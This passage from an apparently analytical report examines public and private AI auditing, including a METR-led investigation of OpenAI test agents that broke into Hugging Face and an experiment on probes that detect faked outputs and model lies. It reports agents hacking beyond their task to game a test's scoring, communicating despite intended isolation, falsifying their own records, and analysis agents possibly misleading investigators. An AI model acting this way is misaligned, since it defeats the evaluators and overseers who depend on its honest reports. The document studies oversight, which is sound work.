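In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The pause would last while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. Officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models and share the results inside the government.

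Reports on Chinese models resumed about five weeks later. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute followed on 23 July. NIST's list also includes a later report on GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in August, along with guidance on handling incidents and a draft on testing practices. It has no new report on an American company's model.

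American models now appear in these documents only for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment names older ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment refers to the strongest competitors only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". They completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, but the text doesn't link these results to companies.

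So the lasting change is that the centre no longer publishes reports on American models, though it had published few before. Most of the model reports on NIST's list from before June are also about Chinese systems, and a joint pre-release test with the British institute dates from when the centre still had its original name. Officials either made an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the order in July.

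The executive order also moved part of the work elsewhere by telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible, because outside researchers and companies build on it. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

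There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker. But a report can give the overall result without the method, as the Kimi K3 assessment does. If nobody outside the government sees the result, customers, insurers and foreign regulators can still rely only on the company's own claims.

### Access to the companies' models

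Neither body has a legal right to examine a model, so both depend on voluntary agreements. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March that agreements with frontier AI companies gave the American centre privileged access to models before and after release. The companies also waived their terms of service so that staff could try to bypass the models' safeguards. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do.

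In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, which is a lot of work for a few dozen people. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation.

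The centre gets more done with its staff by working with others. It leads a taskforce on national-security testing that includes the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and it has research agreements with outside evaluators such as METR and RAND. A partnership with the company Scale AI produced its first test 20 months after it was announced. The test has 600 chemistry questions on subjects with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale had the capacity to build tests, while the government chose the subject and contributed knowledge of the risks. Scale, which has a commercial interest in working for the government, says it could easily make more.

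Transformer noticed that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is only indirect evidence, because the centre may have found some that the companies didn't mention.

### How many public auditors a country needs

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of public employees to audit AI. The paper compares nine existing auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and nuclear power plant cybersecurity, and examines why public bodies audit some industries themselves and leave others to private firms.

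Public bodies do more of the auditing where failures could be very harmful, the risks are poorly understood, checking is expensive and the auditor sees sensitive information. They also do more where a few companies dominate the market, because fewer audits are needed. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should be directly involved in testing frontier models for critical risks, especially where testers need access to a model's internals. Private auditors, supervised by a public body, could check how a company is run and how well it protects its systems against intruders, and could run simple question-and-answer tests.

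The staffing estimates are based on the number of public employees who work on audits in each industry, scaled to an American AI industry worth $25 billion. Aviation has about 1,800 such employees, which scales to between 600 and 900. Medical devices have about 1,200, which scales to between 100 and 200. Nuclear cybersecurity has only 40, but the industry is so small that the scaled figure is 1,250 to 2,000. The scaled figures for accounting and telecoms equipment, where private firms do most of the checking, are below 30.

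The estimates range from under 30 to 2,000, depending mostly on the comparison chosen. Stein and colleagues call them rough first approximations and acknowledge that demand for audits may not match the size of the AI industry. They also report how many people other regulators employ, but don't measure how well those regulators do their jobs. The AI industry has grown so much since 2024 that the same method would now give much higher numbers, although the number of companies with frontier models has not grown nearly as fast.

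Their other argument for a large staff, which depends less on scaling, assumes that gathering evidence about a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. A centre with 22 employees could then study one threat properly, perhaps two, before anyone was free to work on the next model. IFP's list of tasks also implies a large staff, since its $84 million budget would pay for about 185 people by the calculation above. But IFP compared its estimates with UK AISI's staffing, so its support isn't fully independent. The government probably needs hundreds of staff if it is to do the most sensitive tests itself. UK AISI is near the bottom of that range, and CAISI is far below it.

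### Why the American centre is so much smaller

Most of the difference in staff comes from the budget. The centre could not employ 100 technical staff on $10 million, whatever its pay or hiring rules. Higher pay would reduce the number it could employ. With an average salary of $300,000, the IFP formula gives 14 people instead of 22. Higher pay could still be worthwhile, since 14 excellent researchers may find more than 22 average ones, but Congress would have to provide more money for the centre to have both higher pay and more staff.

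Pay probably explains the shortage of experts in both governments better than it explains why the Americans have fewer than the British. The top advertised salaries are almost the same, and the British institute has still recruited from leading AI companies. The American citizenship rule is a more likely cause of the gap, because it excludes good candidates whatever the salary. Changing the rule would also cost less than increasing the budget, at least for work that needs no security clearance.

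UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, so legal powers can't explain the gap. But it is better connected within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and shares its findings with regulators. The American centre's responsibilities are not written into law, so the White House has been able to give some of them to other agencies. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write them into law, which might make the centre a safer place to build a career.

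The British institute has also changed leaders. Its careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as former chief scientist and former research director, and it appointed an interim director in September 2025. But it has kept a large budget and still offers researchers the chance to publish. The American centre lost two directors, its control over publication and part of its cyber work within a few months. Nobody has measured how many candidates this put off, but as long as the White House can dismiss a director in four days, a bigger budget would probably attract fewer good people than the formula suggests.

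## The outside investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

Like the government testing bodies, private evaluators can examine a company's models only if the company gives them access. The break-in did not trigger any mandatory reporting, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), but OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, to investigate. METR is private, though UK AISI is one of its donors and it has a contract with the European AI Office. A government that wants private auditors to do most of the auditing would have to rely on groups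 like METR.

### The terms

The investigators published their findings and the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to deal with gaps in the data.

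The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in a blog post a day earlier: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, because 30% to 40% of its targets, by its designers' estimate, are impossible to hack in the permitted way. This finding is useful, but it also puts part of the blame on a test that OpenAI did not design.

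The agreement left out three other questions that METR's post had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the link between training and the agents' motives was central to what METR wanted such investigations to examine, so its omission was serious. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

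OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, not 7 to 13 July as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. However, nearly all the records that the investigators saw date from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation's scope excluded both.

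About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore could not rerun the agents under different conditions, which would have been the obvious way to test why the agents joined the attack.

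OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the investigators' private report. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that, apart from the gaps they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

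Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a company that reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". He made the comment in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, about a similar condition in a proposal by Anthropic. The OpenAI case was not that bad, since the published report contains plenty that embarrasses the company. But readers must rely on the investigators' assurance that the missing material doesn't matter.

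### Why the extra visits mattered

On their first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and later received about 200 more. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of intrusion. By the end of the second visit, the investigators suspected that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%.

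On the third visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The transcripts came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators estimate that the combined records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They learned only on this visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. They would probably have missed this if the work had ended after two days, as planned.

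Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the three investigators could not read everything, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Their summaries also tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

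OpenAI gave the investigators free use of the model, worth about $400,000. By the Institute for Progress's formula, that is more than half of what CAISSI could spend on compute in a year.

### What the investigators could and could not conclude

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that agents generally joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did.

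The investigators are less sure how much the agents tried to deceive people. They found only rare, weak signs of deception, but they relied on AI analysis that could have missed stronger ones. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification might leave no trace.

The outside investigators could not say why the model behaved this way, whether it would have gone further, or whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent another attack. OpenAI's own report came out the same day as theirs. They did not see it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI also engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

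The investigation produced a detailed account of the agents' behaviour, but it was not an audit of OpenAI because the investigators did not judge the company's conduct against any standard. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, because it chose to hand over records that made the findings more serious.

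### An auditor for every role

The team lacked some of the skills it needed, and more time would not have supplied them. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one "can't be audited". The OpenAI investigation fits this argument fairly well, since the investigators concentrated on the agents' behaviour and relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in. A fuller investigation would have needed specialists in computer forensics and in training large models.

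The rule is too strict if taken literally. An accounting firm can audit a bank without having a counterpart for every employee, and an auditor who checks a single claim needs only the skills relevant to it. But an audit of a whole company, like the one Brundage and colleagues recommend, would require something much closer to what Chiodo describes.

He also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are no more useful to them than none. The investigators received 1.2 million entries from the message board and were able to use them with the help of AI tools, which counts against his claim about documents. His claim about people has some support, because the investigators also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together.

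### How many people can do this work

METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). In November 2026 its website listed 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. By then they included Greenblatt, the outsider on the OpenAI team. In October, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic's offices, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). If all six are technical staff, about a quarter of METR's listed technical staff are working at Anthropic.

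Few other organisations do comparable work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and reports early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. METR, UK AISI and CAISI may have 150 to 200 people in total who can test frontier models, while Anthropic alone employs thousands. If each threat needs up to a dozen auditors, as Stein and colleagues estimate, a pool of that size would run out quickly.

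### Competing with the companies for staff

Krywko points out that the experts an audit team needs can make far more money elsewhere. According to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a security blogger's attack on METR, the organisation advertised for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583 a year, five days after the investigators' report came out. That is two to three times CAISSI's top advertised salary. AI companies can also offer shares, which a nonprofit does not have. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, so they cannot make up the difference by investing in it.

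METR probably needs such a specialist for its own protection too. Ottenheimer notes that METR disclosed in the same week that a thief had used a stolen key to spend about $600,000 of its model credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. Companies reluctant to share secrets with outside auditors will see this as a reason for caution.

METR's growth is now probably limited more by the supply of qualified people than by money. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. This is about seven times CAISSI's annual budget. It would pay roughly 145 specialists for a year at about $490,000 each, the midpoint of the advertised salary range, before any other costs. The commitments may cover several years, however.

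### The dispute over METR's ties to the companies

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

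METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. However, companies usually discuss board seats for some time before filling them, so the dates don't completely settle the matter.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi more generally that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. They are right about the expertise, and NTIA had a similar worry about strict independence rules. The community's small size explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them less of a problem. A large accounting firm can replace an auditor whose spouse has an interest in the client, while an evaluator with 25 technical staff may have nobody else with the right skills.

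Gyges makes the fullest case against METR, in an essay about its work with Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Readers can then discount METR's findings, but the disclosures don't make those findings more independent.

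The argument about money is weaker in places. METR refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Gyges traces a $10 million grant to METR through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits having no proof. The free tokens are a clearer benefit because METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, so it would lose something valuable if companies stopped supplying them.

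Evaluators disagree about payment. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in established industries. Fees would help evaluators hire, but would also give them a client to please, as New York's auditors have.

The investigators' own report is the best evidence that they were under pressure. Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls when they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with no friends at OpenAI would have faced the same pressure, because the company could have declined to invite anyone next time.

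## An experiment on how much access, data and compute an audit needs

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the model behind most of the attack. Auditors who face such limits usually ask for more access, and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published an experiment that measures how much each extra level of access helps an auditor, and whether more data or compute would help as much.

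The experiment found that how much access, data and compute an auditor needs depends on the audit. To learn whether a model treats two groups differently, an auditor needs many queries but very little access. To catch a company that fakes its model's answers, an auditor needs to see inside the model, and no number of queries can replace that access.

### How the experiment works

The researchers first choose a property to measure, such as how differently a model treats men and women, and a score for how well an auditor measures it. They then build a small neural network, called a probe, to stand in for the auditor. The probe estimates the property from whatever information the auditor is allowed to see. The researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer and score it on cases that were not in its training data.

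Next they vary three resources together: access, data and compute. The lowest level of access is the model's final answer. Higher levels add the numerical confidence behind that answer, then the activations in the model's hidden layers, one layer at a time, from the layer nearest the output back towards the input. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the size of the probe, measured in parameters (the numbers it learns in training). The researchers train a probe 64 times for every combination, because random choices in the process affect the results.

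Finally, they draw lines connecting the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines connecting places of equal height on a map. If a line runs from high access and little data to low access and plenty of data, an auditor can substitute one for the other. If adding more of a resource never raises the score, that resource doesn't help with that audit. The scores are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

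The method works only on models that the researchers have full access to, because they have to test every level of access. Outsiders could not use it on a company's closed model.

### Fairness gaps in 1,650 classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here yes or no. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

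In the invented New York example, the tool selected 47% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 0.07. (New York's impact ratio divides one rate by the other, while the fairness gap subtracts them.) Goyal and colleagues score the probe by its mean absolute error:

mean absolute error = average of | estimated gap − true gap |

If two classifiers have true gaps of 0.10 and 0.20 and the probe estimates 0.13 and 0.15, its errors are 0.03 and 0.05, so the mean absolute error is 0.04.

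The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each takes five inputs, one of which marks the group. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 is bigger than the gap in the New York example, so an auditor with too few queries could easily miss discrimination.

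The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. Ordinary sampling theory supports this. If an auditor subtracts one group's observed selection rate from the other's, and both rates are near 50%, then with 50 queries per group the standard error (the typical sampling error) is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10. With five queries per group it is 0.32, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 5,000 per group.

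The result for compute is less convincing. With 100 queries, the probe in the main results has to read a list of 5,450 numbers, most of them distances between pairs of queries. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that with an input that long, the smallest probes could have only one or two neurons per layer. They tried four ways of presenting the queries, with similar results, but all four produce long lists. An auditor who subtracts two averages doesn't need a neural network. Some of the benefit of a bigger probe probably comes from the long input.

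The result for access fits the experience of New York's auditors, who complained much more about trouble getting records from vendors than about being unable to look inside the software.

### Faked answers from 1,500 classifiers

In the second task, the probe has to determine from a query and the response whether the response is genuine or the developer has cheated. For example, an auditor might submit an applicant whom the model rejects, and the developer might send back the model's answer for a similar applicant whom the model accepts.

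Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this. For each query, they picked a substitute that was as similar as possible but got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. When they didn't match the confidence, the substitutes tended to be borderline cases, and the model's low confidence revealed the substitution almost every time.

The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen faked response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

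Probes given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, adding the model's confidence raised this by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it preserves details of the input that later layers lose. These gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which includes probes with a single query per model that did little better than guessing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely did better.

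The developer in this experiment cheats by swapping the input, but passes on the true activations for the swapped input. A more determined developer would fake the activations too. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping one answer, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. An auditor who can run the model without going through the company avoids the problem altogether.

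Cen, one of the three researchers, also co-wrote *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which says one advantage of black-box audits is that their results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The second task suggests that this is true only if the auditor queries the real system, for instance through the same interface as customers.

### Lies in four language models

The third task uses real language models with downloadable weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are parameters in billions). The models' replies come from Liars' Bench, a dataset that other researchers had already collected and labelled. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When one user asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama said it was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply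 counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right.

The probe receives a transcript, which is one question and its reply, but not the instruction. With more access it also receives eight numbers that summarise the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and then up to six hidden layers. Each level of access includes the levels before it. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probe, which has 30,000 parameters.

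| Transcripts | Access | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Text only | 0.614 | 0.791 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| 100 | One hidden layer | 0.849 | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.983 |
| 3,000 | Text only | 0.798 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.855 |
| 3,000 | Word probabilities | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| 3,000 | One hidden layer | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| 3,000 | Six hidden layers | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

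Giving the auditor access to the hidden layer nearest the output adds 0.13 on average, and each further layer adds 0.01 or less. Mistral is a partial exception, because its word probabilities help about as much as that first layer when data is plentiful, and one of its deeper layers still adds a little.

Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.05 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes, which also suggests that probe size hardly matters here.

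Scores this high overstate how well a test would work in use, where lies may be much rarer than in this dataset. A test with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. That is excellent when roughly half the replies are lies, as they are here. But if only 100 of a model's 100,000 replies were lies, the test would flag 90 lies and about 5,000 honest replies, and an auditor would have to read them all.

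### Exchanging access for data

On Gemma, 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer give an AUROC of 0.930, and 3,000 transcripts with only the text and word probabilities give 0.932. If a company refuses access to a hidden layer, an auditor could therefore do equally well with 30 times as many transcripts. On Mistral, the ratio is about 17 to one, with 180 transcripts giving 0.884 with a hidden layer and 3,000 giving 0.883 without one.

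On the other two models, more transcripts do not make up for the lack of a hidden layer. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer reach 0.884, far below the 0.983 that 100 transcripts reach with one. The gap on Llama is smaller, at 0.915 against 0.936. More varied data might have closed it, because the first 1,800 transcripts already covered every statement available for training the Llama probes, and the rest only repeated those statements.

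When the exchange works, it takes little compute. If a question and its short reply came to 100 tokens, 3,000 transcripts would use 300,000 tokens, or 0.3% of the 100 million that Kimi K3 could use in one attempt at the simulated network. But the auditor also has to know which training transcripts are lies, and that is much easier with simple facts than with, say, a model's account of its own plans.

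Access to word probabilities goes beyond ordinary black-box access. With the text alone, 3,000 transcripts give a score of 0.925 on Gemma, just short of the target. On Mistral they give 0.798, well below the score from 100 transcripts and a hidden layer. An auditor with only the text could therefore substitute more transcripts for hidden-layer access on at most one model in four.

An auditor also can't find out a model's exchange rate without access to its hidden layers, which the company is refusing to give. Auditors would have to guess the rate from open models, and these four differ so much that the guess could easily be wrong. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement set for one model may not suit another.

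### Lies of a kind the probe had not met

Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on three new kinds of lie, in which the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately picks the wrong option, or misdescribes its own character. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

More access sometimes lowered the probe's score. When Llama picked wrong options on purpose, the probe scored 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers, which is no better than guessing. Those replies are a single letter, so they contain very little for a probe to analyze. When Qwen denied knowing something, more access raised the score from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87.

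Once the probe had access to hidden layers, more data also tended to lower its scores on new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, although it helped for some models. A probe given a lot of detail probably learns the peculiarities of the lies it was trained on. It may even have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to deceive, which would not help it detect lies told without such an instruction.

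This is probably the most important result for anyone auditing frontier models for deception, because auditors worry most about lies that a model tells without being instructed to, and they will rarely have labelled examples of those lies.

### What compute means here

The experiment measures compute by the size of the probe, which has at most 200,000 parameters at each level of access. That is far smaller than a language model, but in the fairness task the largest probes were more than 200 times the size of the classifiers they audited, which have 865 parameters each. An auditor of a frontier model will never have a probe that large relative to the model.

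The experiment used most of its compute to train probes, whereas a real audit uses most of it to run the model. Running the four language models took about seven GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for an hour), while the main rounds of probe training for the three tasks took about 3,700. The outside investigators of OpenAI, by contrast, used about $400,000 worth of a frontier model.

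The finding that compute adds little to lie detection doesn't mean that auditors can manage with small budgets. Each query to a frontier model costs money, so most of what the experiment counts as data would be a compute expense for an auditor. If an auditor replaces access with 30 times as many queries, the company, the auditor or a public computing programme has to pay for them. The bill is trivial for one-sentence replies, but for agents that work for hours on a task it could be the largest cost in the audit.

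Two of the three tasks also use small artificial classifiers, and the third uses open models that were well behind the frontier by the time the study came out. The broad pattern is believable because it has a simple explanation in each task, but the exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to a frontier model.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The experiment supports this claim for faked answers and mostly supports it for lies, but doesn't support it for fairness gaps. However, they had also noted that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A small fairness gap shows that outcomes are similar for two groups in the cases tested, which may be all that a law requires, but it doesn't explain how the model reached those outcomes.

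They also argued that black-box tests can prove that a failure exists but not that it doesn't. Their example is a model that flatters its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only look for flattery in test conversations. An auditor who sees the activations can check whether they reveal if the user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, the model can't tailor its answers to the user's politics. But the lie detector in the experiment uses the same basic technique and did poorly on new lies, so an auditor who finds no sign of the user's politics may just have a bad probe.

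The experiment leaves out the kinds of access that Casper and colleagues valued most. The probes had no access to the model's weights or gradients (a gradient shows how a small change to an input would change the output), and the experiment included no fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count access to some activations as only grey-box access. They report that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 began as white-box attacks on open ones. Even if the second hidden layer adds little to the first, the experiment doesn't show how much fine-tuning would add.

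Earlier experiments cited by Goyal and colleagues give mixed evidence on how much greater access helps. In one, teams tried to discover a goal that researchers had secretly trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to ordinary queries did not. In another, white-box lie detectors were only slightly better than black-box ones.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit, which would let auditors and companies bargain. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, instead propose fixed levels of access. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a model with significantly greater abilities, and white-box access for a step change. Casper also co-wrote that proposal.

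Considering both the model's danger and the auditor's question makes sense, but bargaining has a risk that fixed levels avoid. Casper and colleagues warned that audit norms tend to stick once regulators adopt them. A regulator that accepts extra transcripts in place of access today may struggle to ask for more access when a later audit needs it.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies' fears about access have some basis. People have used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of closed models, extract some of their training data and collect answers for training rival models. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, according to Charnock and colleagues, so the data-for-access trades on Gemma and Mistral would still expose some information about the models. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for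 several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Casper and colleagues think that precautions can reduce these risks to about the level that companies already accept from their own staff. Employees may even pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire from one another. Auditors could analyse a model without being able to copy it, or develop tests on a mock version and submit them to be run on the real one. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, into nuclear facilities.

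Hiding the weights isn't enough to protect them, because an auditor might be able to reconstruct them from other outputs, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards take up staff time that the company may not be able to spare. Some of the privacy tools they discuss are still too slow for very large computations.

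The lie experiment suggests a compromise in which the company shares less data. For each hidden layer, Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole reply and compressed them from several thousand numbers to 256 before giving them to the probes. A company could do this itself and send the auditor only the 256 numbers for each layer. Nobody has tested how much those numbers would reveal, and an auditor would have to trust the company to compute them honestly, which is the weakness the second task exposed.

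The privacy objection applies mainly to training data and to records of users' conversations, which can contain personal information. It applies much less to activations produced by the auditor's own questions.

Companies also have less respectable reasons to limit access. Casper and colleagues point out that a deep audit could expose weak performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these motives from the more respectable ones. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

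In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

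Auditors also depend on the company for data. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers at one developer had higher query limits than ordinary customers but were still capped, and none had continuous access before release for more than five weeks. An auditor who gives up access in return for data still needs the same company to agree, although data is probably easier for the company to grant.

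Protecting secrets can also make the shortage of auditors worse. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. That would make leaks between rivals less likely, but the few people who can do this work could then each serve only one company at a time.

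## Computing power for researchers outside the companies

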